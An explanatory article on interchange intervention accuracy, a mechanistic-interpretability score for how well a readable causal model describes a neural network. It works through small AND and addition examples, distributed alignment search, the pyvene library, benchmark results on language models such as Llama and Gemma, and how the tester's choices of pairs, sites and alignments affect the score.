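# Interchange intervention accuracy: measuring how well a neural network realizes a causal model

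## What does interchange intervention accuracy measure?

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) scores a hypothesis about how a neural network computes its answers, stated as a small algorithm that a person can read. To test the hypothesis, researchers run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input, and check whether the output is the one the algorithm predicts. IIA is the share of these swaps for which it is. The measure comes from Atticus Geiger, Thomas Icard, Christopher Potts and their colleagues at Stanford University. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer trained networks into algorithms people can understand. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses IIA to test an account of how the language model Llama does addition.

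Anyone with a network's weights can trace every multiplication that led to an answer, as Stanford AI Lab points out in an introduction to the method. But the trace reveals very little about what the network is doing, and testing the network on new examples only shows whether its answers are right. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, trained image classifiers on 60,000 pictures of three-digit numbers in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The classifiers made no errors on held-out pictures of the same kind. When the researchers edited single digits so that colour and shape could conflict, the classifiers disagreed with the shape-based label on 26% of the edits, about as often as a rule that used only colour would. More pictures of the original kind would not have exposed the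 problem, because colour and shape never conflict in them.

So a network can give right answers without reaching them by the steps we suppose. IIA tests the steps.

### Swapping a partial sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with the example of a network that always adds three numbers correctly. A person might add the first two numbers and then add the third, and we can conjecture that the network does the same.

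The conjecture can be written as a high-level causal model, which is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes it from other variables. The inputs are X, Y and Z, the intermediate variables are S1 = X + Y and W = Z, and the output is S1 + W. An intervention replaces one variable's rule with a fixed value, and everything downstream is computed as usual. In an interchange intervention, that value is the one the variable takes when the model runs on a second input.

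For example, suppose the model is run on a base input of (1, 2, 3), and a source input of (4, 5, 6) supplies the replacement value for S1. The base input gives S1 = 3 and an output of 6, and the source input gives S1 = 9 and an output of 15. Replacing S1 with 9 in the base run adds 9 to the base input's third number, so the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12, which neither input produces by itself.

The same operation works on the network, since a network is also a causal model, with neurons as variables and weights as rules. The tester first specifies which part of the network is supposed to hold S1. This correspondence is called an alignment, and the chosen part, such as some neurons in one layer, is called the site. The tester runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and records the state at the site, then runs it on (1, 2, 3), replaces the state at the site with the recorded one, and lets the run finish.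 The intervention succeeds if the network outputs 12. If matching interventions on the causal model and the network always have matching effects, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network.

Many researchers call the swap "activation patching". In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) note that this term is also used for other operations, such as setting neurons to zero. They reserve "interchange intervention" for the swap described here.

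A probe, a small model trained to read information off the internal state, is the usual way to look for the partial sum directly, but it can mislead. Geiger and colleagues construct an addition network with three hidden neurons, which compute x + y, x + y + z, and z, and an output that reads only the second. A probe finds x + y perfectly in the first neuron, yet overwriting that neuron's 3 with a 9 leaves the output at 6. When x, y, and z are digits from 0 to 9, there are a million ordered pairs of inputs, and the swap gives the predicted answer only for the 6.7% of pairs in which both inputs have the same x + y.

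If we rewire the output to add the first and third neurons and ignore the middle one, the swap now succeeds on every pair. The network still gives the same answer as before on every input, so no test on ordinary inputs could distinguish the two versions.

### The formula

The name and the formula arrived a little later, in a paper that first appeared in December 2021. There Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define the score for one variable V of the causal model. In slightly simplified notation:

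$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|I|^2}\sum_{b,\,s\,\in\, I}\mathbf{1}\Big[\,\mathrm{IntInv}(H^*, b, s, V) = \kappa\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(N, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)\Big]$$

- $I$ is the set of all inputs, and $b$ and $s$ are the base and the source. The sum runs over ordered pairs, so (b, s) and (s, b) count separately.
- $\mathrm{IntInv}(M, b, s, V)$ is the output of a model $M$ on the base when $V$ has the value it takes on the source.
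- $H^*$ is the causal model with every intermediate variable except $V$ folded into the remaining rules.
- $N$ is the network, and $\Pi(V)$ is the set of neurons that the alignment assigns to $V$.
- $\kappa$ turns the network's raw output into a label. A classifier outputs one number per class, and $\kappa$ typically picks the class with the highest number. Without it there would be nothing to compare, since the causal model outputs a symbol and the network a list of real numbers.
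- $\mathbf{1}[\dots]$ is 1 if the two sides are equal and 0 if they aren't.

When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, so the pair only tests whether the network and the causal model give the same output for that input. IIA computed on only these pairs is therefore ordinary accuracy.

For most real tasks, testers can't run all the pairs, so they draw a random sample. Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, accordingly write IIA as an expected value over pairs of prompts. A reported score is an estimate, and Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, works out its margin of error. By the simplest bound, estimating the true value to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 swaps, and estimating it to within one point takes about 18,400. These figures hold only if the tester fixes the number of swaps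 beforehand. A tester who watches the running score and stops when it looks good needs a wider interval, which Asiaee also supplies.

### A network that computes AND

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the formula with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should output true only if both are true. It has two hidden neurons:

$$h_1 = 0.45\,x_1 + 0.05\,x_2 \qquad h_2 = 0.05\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

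and it outputs true if $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ is positive.

| Input | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 − 1 | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.05 | true |
| (1, 0) | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | false |
| (0, 1) | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | false |
| (0, 0) | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | false |

All four answers are right. The causal model has variables V1 and V2, which hold the first and second inputs, and an output that is true when both are true. The alignment pairs V1 with h1 and V2 with h2.

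Start with V1. There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs, and after a swap the causal model predicts true when the source's first input and the base's second input are both 1. Four pairs meet that condition. The network adds h1 from the source to h2 from the base:

- source (1, 1), base (1, 1): 0.50 + 0.55 = 1.05, true
- source (1, 1), base (0, 1): 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00, false
- source (1, 0), base (1, 1): 0.45 + 0.55 = 1.00, false
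- source (1, 0), base (0, 1): 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95, false

So three swaps fail. On the other 12 pairs the causal model predicts false, and the network also outputs false. The count for V2 is the same by symmetry, so 26 of the 32 swaps succeed, an IIA of 81.25%.

The weights explain the failures. The two large weights, 0.45 and 0.5, add up to only 0.95, which is below the threshold. The network gets (1, 1) right because each neuron also receives 0.05 from the input it isn't supposed to track, and it needs both of these contributions. The swaps remove one or both. In the last case above, the hidden neurons hold 0.45 and 0.50, a combination that no ordinary input can produce, so ordinary testing could not have covered this case.

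One training step on that last swap, with the causal model's answer as the target, raises IIA to 100%. The large weights rise to 0.5012 and 0.5512, and the other parameters shift a little. The network's answers on the four ordinary inputs do not change.

### Cliques and impactful pairs

This score was not the main result of the 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues, where people usually look for the measure's origin. Geiger, Kyle Richardson and Potts had already used the swap itself in 2020.

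The task in 2021 was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and labels their relation as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The sentences were artificial and contained many quantifiers and negations. A version of the language model BERT labeled 88% of the pairs correctly. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT first computed the relation between matching phrases, such as "stale bread" and "bread", and then used it to reach the final label, as a logician's procedure would. They tested one type of phrase at a time.

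For each hypothesis, they took 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and ran swaps on all million ordered pairs. They then built a graph of the examples, joining two if the swap succeeded in both directions. Their score was the size of the largest clique, which is the largest set of examples that are all joined to each other. Every swap within a clique works, so the causal model is an exact abstraction of the network on those examples. They argued that a plain count of successful swaps lacks this theoretical justification, but they also plotted success rates to show where in BERT the swaps worked.

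They also required the clique to contain at least one impactful pair, meaning a base and source for which the causal model predicts that the swap changes the output. The AND network shows why a requirement like this is necessary. Only 8 of its 32 swaps are impactful, so a site with no influence on the output would agree with the causal model on the other 24 and score 75%, close to the 81.25% above. On the impactful pairs alone, that site scores 0% and the AND network scores 50%. However, requiring only one impactful pair per clique establishes little more than that the network uses the variable somewhere in the set.

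The best result was a clique of 383 examples, for the relation between the two object noun phrases at a site in BERT's fourth layer. A weaker LSTM network, which got 46% of the sentences right, had no clique larger than 25 examples for any hypothesis. The researchers also tried variants of the best hypothesis with a word added or removed. The closest variant reached 372 examples, so the method distinguished BERT from the LSTM far more clearly than it distinguished between similar hypotheses about BERT.

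### Training a network to pass

IIA got its name in a paper on interchange intervention training, which changes a network by using the swap that tests it as a training example. The researcher picks a causal model and an alignment, performs a swap, and trains the network to output what the causal model outputs under the same swap. The error signal flows back through the base run and, from the site downward, through the source run, so the weights below the site receive two updates. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the training loss reaches zero over all pairs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network. The loss is a sum of terms that can't be negative, so if it is zero, every term must be zero, and a zero term means that the outputs match. The converse is false, since the repaired AND network has an IIA of 100% and a loss above zero.

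The main demonstration uses images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, arranged in a two-by-two grid. The top-left digit determines which other digit is the answer: top right for 0 to 3, bottom left for 4 to 6, and bottom right for 7 to 9. The training images leave out certain digits in certain positions (there is never a 1, 2 or 3 at top right), and the test set is shifted to check how well the network handles the omitted cases. The causal model has a variable for each digit, and the alignment assigns each variable to the matching quadrant of an early layer in ResNet18, a standard image network.

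| Training method | Accuracy, training set | Accuracy, test set | IIA, training set | IIA, test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 99.10% | 0.00% | 88.80% | 20.60% |
| Interchange intervention training | 99.60% | 93.93% | 99.00% | 94.85% |
| The same, without swaps between quadrants | 99.41% | 0.09% | 99.47% | 16.88% |
| Data augmentation | 99.40% | 90.90% | 98.90% | 92.00% |

Under standard training, the network has an IIA of 88.80% on the training data but gets every test image wrong. Geiger and colleagues attribute the high score to the architecture, since convolutional layers keep information from different parts of an image separate. So a network can have a fairly high IIA on familiar inputs and still fail completely on unfamiliar ones.

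The third row shows this more clearly. In the full method, some swaps copy a digit's state from one quadrant into another, which makes sense because all four variables hold the same kind of value. Without those swaps, IIA on the training data is just as high, at 99.47%, but test accuracy falls to almost zero. The cross-quadrant swaps probably help because they can copy a 2 from the bottom left into the top-right state, even though no training image has a 2 in the top right. Data augmentation does something similar with pixels, pasting quadrants of one image into another and labeling the result with the causal model, and it gets most of the same benefit. So we shouldn't attribute the whole jump from 0% to 93.93% to better internal structure.

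The same paper's experiment with BERT, again on natural language inference, gives better evidence that IIA measures something other than behaviour. A model trained with data augmentation answered essentially perfectly but had very low IIA. Interchange intervention training brought both accuracy and IIA close to 100% when the aligned site was in layer 6 or later. Other researchers have since adapted the training method to other problems, including explaining classifiers that combine text and images, in *CAuSE* (2025), and predicting blood glucose, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025).

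### What a perfect score guarantees, and what a lower one means

If a tester runs every pair of inputs and the score is 1, the causal model with V as its only intermediate variable is a causal abstraction of the network under the chosen alignment. This can be proved, but it covers only the inputs in the set and the internal states that some input produces at the site, not arbitrary values that one might write there.

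It also concerns one variable at a time. If a causal model has several intermediate variables, the tester also has to swap them together, each from its own source input. Geiger and colleagues describe a toy task with 81 possible inputs and two intermediate variables. Swapping either variable alone takes 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs, while swapping both takes 531,441 triples of one base and two sources.

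The formula compares only outputs, so, as Muratore and Mathis observe, the causal model's variables, rules and graph affect the score only through the answer they yield under the swap. For example, a second addition model could store twice the partial sum and halve it before adding z. It would predict the same output as the original under every swap, so the two models must receive the same score on any network.

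Scores in practice are below 1. The 2025 theory handles these with approximate abstraction, a graded version of the exact relation. Grading the relation requires a measure of how similar the network's result is to the causal model's, a probability distribution over interventions, and a statistic that summarizes the similarities. IIA is the special case where similarity is 1 for equal outputs and 0 for unequal ones, and the statistic is the average. If the resulting number is above a cutoff η, the causal model is an η-approximate abstraction of the network. In the AND example, the causal model is a 0.8-approximate abstraction of the network before its repair.

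Other choices are possible. Sander Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Joseph Halpern proposed in 2019 to take the worst case instead of the average, and by that standard the AND network would do as badly with one failed swap as with six. The theory also leaves the value of η open. Geiger and colleagues think the right metric depends on the situation, since for safety reasons one might need a perfectly faithful account on some inputs and care less about others.

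Interchange intervention accuracy is an average, so it doesn't show where the failures are. A score of 90% could mean that failures are spread thinly over all inputs, or that 5% of the inputs fail in every pair they enter, as base or as source, while the causal model describes the network exactly on the remaining 95%. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses the graph of successful pairs to distinguish such cases.

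## How is the measure used to find a variable inside a network?

Computing IIA requires an alignment, but in a trained network nobody knows in advance which neurons hold a variable. So researchers try many alignments and keep the one with the highest IIA.

The obvious search, testing one group of neurons after another, quickly becomes infeasible because there are too many groups. A layer of 32 neurons has about 600 million subsets of 16. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) estimate that scoring them all would take 600 million seconds, or 19 years. For a state of 768 neurons in BERT, their estimate has 59 digits.

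Even with unlimited time, the search might find nothing, because there may be no group of neurons that corresponds to the variable. Networks often spread one variable over many neurons, each of which also helps represent other variables. Swapping a neuron's value then changes part of several variables at once.

### Rotate, swap, rotate back

The same paper introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for directions instead of neurons. The state at a site is a list of numbers, so we can picture it as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A rotation describes the same point with new axes, each of which is a weighted mix of neurons. It loses no information, since rotating back recovers the original numbers. DAS uses gradient descent to learn a rotation after which one variable of the causal model has some of the new axes to itself. One training step goes like this:

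1. Run the network on the base input and on the source input, and record the state at the site each time.
2. Rotate both states.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state, and keep the rest.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run, and let the run finish.
5. Compare the network's output with the causal model's output under the matching intervention, and adjust the rotation to shrink the difference.

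Only the rotation changes. The network's weights and the causal model stay fixed throughout. For one variable and one source, steps 2 to 4 amount to

$$h_{\text{new}} = R^{-1}\big(P_0\,R\,h_b + P_1\,R\,h_s\big)$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the base and source states, $R$ is the rotation, $P_1$ keeps the first k coordinates and sets the others to zero, and $P_0$ does the opposite. A second variable gets its own block of coordinates and its own source. If $R$ leaves everything where it is, the formula reduces to an ordinary swap of k neurons.

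Gradient descent can't train the rotation on IIA directly, because IIA counts matches and a tiny turn of the rotation usually changes none of the network's answers, which leaves no slope to follow. DAS instead minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the causal model's answer. Suppose there are two possible answers and the network gives the predicted one a probability of 0.51 on one pair and 0.99 on another. Both count as successes for IIA, but the losses are 0.67 and 0.01. Researchers train the rotation on this loss and then report its IIA. DAS uses the same loss as interchange intervention training, but adjusts the alignment to fit the network instead of the other way round.

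### An AND network turned by 20 degrees

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the idea with another network that computes AND. Its hidden neurons are the two inputs, rotated by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = \cos 20^\circ\,x_1 - \sin 20^\circ\,x_2 \qquad h_2 = \sin 20^\circ\,x_1 + \cos 20^\circ\,x_2$$

The cosine is about 0.940 and the sine about 0.342. The network outputs true if $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive. The sum $h_1 + h_2$ is 1.879 for (1, 1), 1.282 for (1, 0), 0.598 for (0, 1) and 0 for (0, 0), so all four answers are right.

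With the same causal model as before, and V1 and V2 again aligned with $h_1$ and $h_2$, two of the 32 swaps fail:

- swapping $h_1$, source (1, 1), base (0, 1): 0.5977 + 0.9397 = 1.5374
- swapping $h_2$, source (0, 1), base (1, 1): 0.5977 + 0.9397 = 1.5374

In both failures, the causal model predicts true, but the sum is below 1.8. IIA is therefore 30 out of 32, or 93.75%. The failures occur because each neuron mixes the first and second inputs. In the first failure, the copied $h_1$ is 0.598 instead of 0.940 because the source's second input lowers it, and the base's $h_2$ lacks the 0.342 that a first input of 1 would have added.

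Rotating the hidden state by −20 degrees undoes the mixing:

$$y_1 = 0.940\,h_1 + 0.342\,h_2 = x_1 \qquad y_2 = -0.342\,h_1 + 0.940\,h_2 = x_2$$

In these coordinates, the first failing swap turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). Rotating the result back gives the ordinary hidden state for the input (1, 1), with a sum of 1.879, and the network outputs true. Every other swap also produces the hidden state of some ordinary input, so all 32 succeed.

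The causal model was exactly right, and the score was 93.75% because the alignment was wrong. A tester who saw only the score might conclude that the causal model was a good approximation with a few exceptions, since a score below 1 can result from an error in either the causal model or the alignment.

### Equality and entailment

The first real test of DAS used a task from cognitive psychology. The input is four objects w, x, y and z, and the answer is true if w = x and y = z are both true or both false. Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the task until it made no errors on held-out examples. They then compared three causal models that solve the task. One computes whether w = x and whether y = z as intermediate variables, another computes only whether w = x, and the last carries the identity of w forward. Since they balanced the two answers, guessing gives an IIA of about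 0.50.

| Intermediate variables | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | Neuron search, layer 1 | Nearest neuron-aligned solution, layer 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both equalities | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left equality | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The DAS figures are the best results across several network sizes and values of k. For the last column, the researchers replaced the learned rotation with the closest one that maps neurons to neurons.

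The first layer appears to compute the two equalities, and DAS finds them where the neuron-based methods don't. But the directions for "w = x" might store w and x themselves, with later layers comparing them. To check, the researchers froze the rotation and trained a second one inside the subspace it had found, to look for the identity of w. IIA was 0.51, no better than guessing, so the network had reduced the pair to whether w and x were equal.

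In their other experiment, they fine-tuned BERT on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". The label depends on whether one word entails the other, and a negation in the sentences reverses it. The causal model has one variable for the relation between the words and one for negation. DAS searched only the state of the token that BERT uses for classification, and reached an IIA of 1.00 at layer 9. This time the second rotation also succeeded. It split the "entailment" directions into parts for the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. BERT was storing the pair of words there, even though the entailment variable had a perfect score.

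The comparison with neuron search is weaker than it looks. Searching every group of neurons is impossible, so the researchers scored only blocks of adjacent neurons, 32 blocks for the equality network and five for BERT, and could have missed a good group of scattered neurons. The published neuron-search figures for BERT are also identical to those for the equality network in all nine cells, which is probably a copying error. The paper's tables give IIA on the training pairs, from the best of three runs, although plots in the appendix also track the score on unseen pairs.

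### A price check in Alpaca

With DAS, the tester still has to choose k, the number of coordinates to swap. For a state with thousands of dimensions, trying every value would mean thousands of training runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, made k learnable and called the result Boundless DAS. Each rotated coordinate i gets a weight

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i - b_1}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2 - i}{\beta}\right)$$

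where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The weight is close to 1 between the boundaries $b_1$ and $b_2$ and close to 0 outside them. During training the swap blends the two states, taking a share $m_i$ from the source and the rest from the base, so gradient descent can move the boundaries along with the rotation. The temperature β falls as training goes on, which sharpens the edges, and for the final evaluation the researchers round every weight to 0 or 1.

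They tried this on Alpaca, a language model with seven billion parameters. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and the model must answer yes if the amount lies within the range and no otherwise. Alpaca gets 85% right. Wu and colleagues compared four causal models, each of which would get every case right:

| Causal model | Intermediate variable | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
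| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left boundary | Is the amount above the lower bound? | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | The same, and is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The middle of the range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The last column helps interpret the scores in the column before it. A randomly chosen rotation already gets about 0.60, because many of the swaps shouldn't change the answer, so a score of 0.72 is only a modest improvement. Relative to that baseline, the boundary models gain roughly 0.4 and the others about 0.1. The top two models are not really alternatives to each other, because folding one of the two-boundary model's variables into the output rule gives the left-boundary model. The best IIA is higher than Alpaca's accuracy, which is possible because a swap can turn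 a wrong answer into the right one.

The learned rotations also worked on prompts outside their training data. Wu and colleagues trained one on the range from $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 to $5.51, where IIA was 0.95, compared with 0.94 on the original range. When they put irrelevant text in front of the prompt, or asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no", IIA for the two-boundary model was 0.83. These transfer results are better evidence than the main scores, which are maxima over many sites and three random seeds. In the successful runs, each variable took up only 5 to 10% of the state's dimensions.

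Boundless DAS does not choose the site, so Wu and colleagues trained at seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at every token from the amount onwards. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) shortens this sweep. It first makes swaps at many candidate sites, which needs no training and little compute, and records how each swap changes the output. It does the same for each variable in the causal model, then matches the two sets of records using optimal transport, a mathematical method for pairing two collections with the smallest total mismatch. DAS then runs only at the matched sites. On held-out pairs, this was nearly as accurate as the full sweep and about 3.6 times faster on binary addition and 20 times faster on multiple-choice questions.

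### Running the experiment in pyvene

Most of the work in such an experiment is saving the right state from one run and writing it into another. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) describe *pyvene*, an open-source Python library that does this for PyTorch models, including recurrent ones. Their DAS example uses GPT-2 with the base input "The capital of Spain is" and the source input "The capital of Italy is".

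The tester writes a short configuration that names the site (the output of layer 8) and the type of intervention. `VanillaIntervention` is the plain swap, `RotatedSpaceIntervention` is DAS, and `BoundlessRotatedSpaceIntervention` adds the learned boundaries. The example uses `LowRankRotatedSpaceIntervention`, which saves memory by learning only the directions to swap, in this case one. pyvene then wraps the network, and the tester calls it with a batch of base inputs, a batch of source inputs and the position of the country token, where the swap takes place. The call returns the network's output with the swap in place. The causal model's answer is "Rome", so the tester computes the cross-entropy between the network's prediction and "Rome" and uses the gradient to update the rotation. To evaluate the result, the tester makes the same call on new pairs without updating the rotation and counts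 how often the top prediction is the expected word.

Wu and colleagues also used the library to look for gender in the language model Pythia-6.9B, using prompts such as "Sarah walked because" that should be continued with the right pronoun. A linear probe predicted the pronoun with 100% accuracy from almost every layer and token position, while one-dimensional DAS reached a high IIA at far fewer positions and layers. The pronoun could be read from the network nearly everywhere, but in most places changing this information along a single direction did not change the pronoun the model produced.

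### IIA as a benchmark score

The same score can rank all methods for locating variables if each method ends in a swap. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark built on facts about cities, people, verbs, objects and occupations. Suppose a method identifies part of Llama 2's state as the place where a city's continent is stored. The tester copies that part of the state from a sentence about Tokyo into the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", and the model should answer "Asia". The tester then makes the same swap in "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be "French". The first test gives the Cause score, the second gives the Isolation score, and the benchmark reports their average. In effect, this is IIA with half of the weight on impactful pairs.

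Whole-state patching copies the entire state, so it changes the language along with the continent and does badly on the second kind of test. On cities and other entities that the methods had not seen in training, it scored 40.5%. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the state as a much longer list of features with only a few active at once, scored 48.6%, and DAS scored 56.5%. Huang and colleagues then trained DAS on both kinds of test together, which raised its score to 60.1%. Still, no method could change a city's country without disturbing its language, or its latitude without disturbing its longitude.

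Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, cover more tasks and use IIA itself as the score for nearly all of them. For multiple-choice questions, the causal model first works out the position of the right answer and then fetches the letter printed there. If the source's answer is in second place and the tester swaps the position variable, the model should output whichever letter the base prompt has in second place. For addition, the variable is the carried 1. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

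| Method | Answer position, simple questions | Answer position, science questions | Carried 1 | Country of a city |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |
| Selected neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Selected principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
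| Whole-state patching | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |

DAS scores highest in every column. This is expected, because it builds its directions from the causal model's answers, while the three "selected" methods only use those answers to pick from a ready-made list. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as a ceiling for the others. More surprisingly, sparse autoencoder features did no better than the raw neurons, though many researchers had hoped these autoencoders would split the state into meaningful units.

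Every method scores low on the carried 1. On Gemma 2, the smaller model, the scores are at chance, with DAS slightly below the neurons. These models may not carry at all, or they may store the carry in a form that no rotation can isolate. We can't tell which from a benchmark score. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, on a follow-up competition, that adding a non-linear step to DAS raised the country average from 58 to 70 but left the carry score unchanged. They warn that a more flexible method may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model.

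### Two findings from 2026

*Arithmetic in the Wild* examines how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama apparently adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and only later turns 14 into February, although it represents months in a circle and could have stepped round it. The researchers trained DAS separately on months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. On all of them, IIA for the two inputs was above 95% just before the feed-forward block of layer 18. Right after that block, IIA for the starting month dropped by about 80 points, while IIA for the answer rose to 100%. So the model combines the inputs in that block, but these scores alone don't show what it computes. To find out, the researchers took the part of the state that DAS had identified in the August question and copied it into ordinary addition prompts. Across such swaps, the model gave the plain sum,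 here 14, or sometimes that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never a month.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) used Boundless DAS to test several hypotheses that all seemed to be true. A text introduces a technician who uses "they", mentions a customer who uses "she", and returns to the technician. A model could then retrieve the technician's pronoun, repeat the latest one, or fall back on the stereotype for the job. In Gemma 2 9B, these three hypotheses reached an IIA of 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90. But they often predict the same pronoun, so a swap that confirms one can also confirm another. Trinley and colleagues therefore built datasets that distinguish the hypotheses and scored each learned rotation on all of them. The rotation for the latest pronoun behaved differently from the other two, which tended to succeed and fail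 together and may well have found the same part of the state. A weighted mixture of the three hypotheses, fitted using plain swaps without a learned rotation, accounted for 91 to 99.5% of the models' predictions.

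## How much does the score depend on the tester's choices?

Before computing IIA, a tester chooses which pairs of inputs to run, which site and variable to test, and what kind of alignment map to allow. Each choice can change the score substantially, even when the network stays the same.

### Which pairs to run

A swap that does nothing would score 75% on the AND network, because it succeeds whenever the causal model predicts no change. More generally, if the network's ordinary answers are right and a share q of the pairs is impactful, a do-nothing swap scores 1 − q. A swap that also gets a share a of the impactful pairs right scores

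$$\mathrm{IIA} = (1 - q) + q\,a$$

The same IIA can therefore mean different things on different tasks:

| Task and variable | Impactful pairs | Score of a swap that does nothing | Impactful pairs that succeed if IIA is 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND, one of the inputs | 25% | 75% | 60% |
| Equality task, whether w = x | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Sum of three digits, x + y | 93.3% | 6.7% | 89% |

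The second row assumes that w = x holds in half of the inputs. A floor near 50% is typical of tasks with two balanced labels, because guessing at random or always giving the same label gets half of the pairs right. In the third layer of the equality network, for example, DAS reached an IIA of only 0.49 to 0.53 for the two equalities. Geiger and colleagues had therefore found no sign of the equalities in that layer, and the score doesn't mean that the hypothesis was half right.

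On impactful pairs, where the causal model predicts that the swap changes the answer, a swap that does nothing scores zero. But with only two labels, the predicted answer for these pairs is always the opposite of the base answer, so a swap that flips the answer regardless of the source would score 100%. A tester needs both impactful and non-impactful pairs, and should report their scores separately.

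The tester must also decide whether to keep inputs that the network gets wrong. *Bucketing the Good Apples* drops them, so that an ordinary mistake by the network doesn't count against the hypothesis. The resulting score gives no information about how the network arrives at its mistakes.

### Dividing the inputs

An average score doesn't show which inputs a hypothesis fails on, so some researchers divide the inputs into groups. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, to add three numbers X, Y and Z. They then used DAS to look for the separate numbers, the pairwise sums and the total in every layer. DAS could find each separate number up to layer 4, but only the total at layer 11. In the layers between, the separate numbers and pairwise sums all got intermediate scores.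 X + Y scored higher than the other two pairwise sums, probably because GPT-2 processes its input from left to right, so Z can't affect its computation at Y.

The total scored 100% in every layer. This is much less impressive than it sounds, because a causal model that computes the total in one step and then outputs it doesn't describe how the network adds. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model.

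They explain the middle layers by proposing that the network represents different quantities for different inputs, so they divide the inputs among several causal models. For each model, they build a graph in which every pair of inputs gets a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether none, one or both of its swaps succeed. A greedy procedure then assigns each model as large a group of inputs as it can while keeping the group's average weight at a chosen threshold. The remaining inputs go to the trivial model. The hypothesis is stronger when the other models cover more of the inputs.

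They also tried this on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as NOT (NOT X AND Y). With the threshold at 100%, no single causal model covered more than half the inputs, while one combination of models covered 75% and another 88%. With the threshold at 80%, every model and combination covered all the inputs, so an IIA of 80% on this task would not favour any of the hypotheses over the others. Some of the gain at 100% probably comes from selection, since the procedure chooses the groups using the same swaps it scores.

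*Bucketing the Good Apples* addresses that worry by training a classifier to assign new inputs to the groups. Its simplest example is a GPT-2 trained to evaluate "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are comparisons between tokens. The researchers deliberately began with a hypothesis whose only variable was the final answer, and DAS aligned that variable with an early site at an IIA of about 0.78. The inputs split into two groups by whether "A and B" was true. Swaps nearly always succeeded within a group but often failed between groups.

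A site that holds only C would explain this score. The answer equals C when "A and B" is false, and is true whatever C is when "A and B" is true. Suppose A, B and C are independent and each is true half the time. If the source's C is true, the swap succeeds. If the source's C is false, the swap succeeds only when the base and the source agree on "A and B", which happens 62.5% of the time. The expected IIA is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or 81%, close to the observed score. So a site that does not hold the answer can look like a mediocre representation of it. The researchers added "A and B" to the hypothesis, repeated the procedure, and recovered the rest of the formula.

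In a more realistic test, the language model Gemma 2 2B read a list of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model first finds the position of the relevant statement. Only 24% of prompt pairs passed in both directions, but most of the failures came from questions about the middle of the list. Keeping only questions about the first three statements and the last one raised IIA to 90%. A classifier that used features from a sparse autoencoder raised it to 98%.

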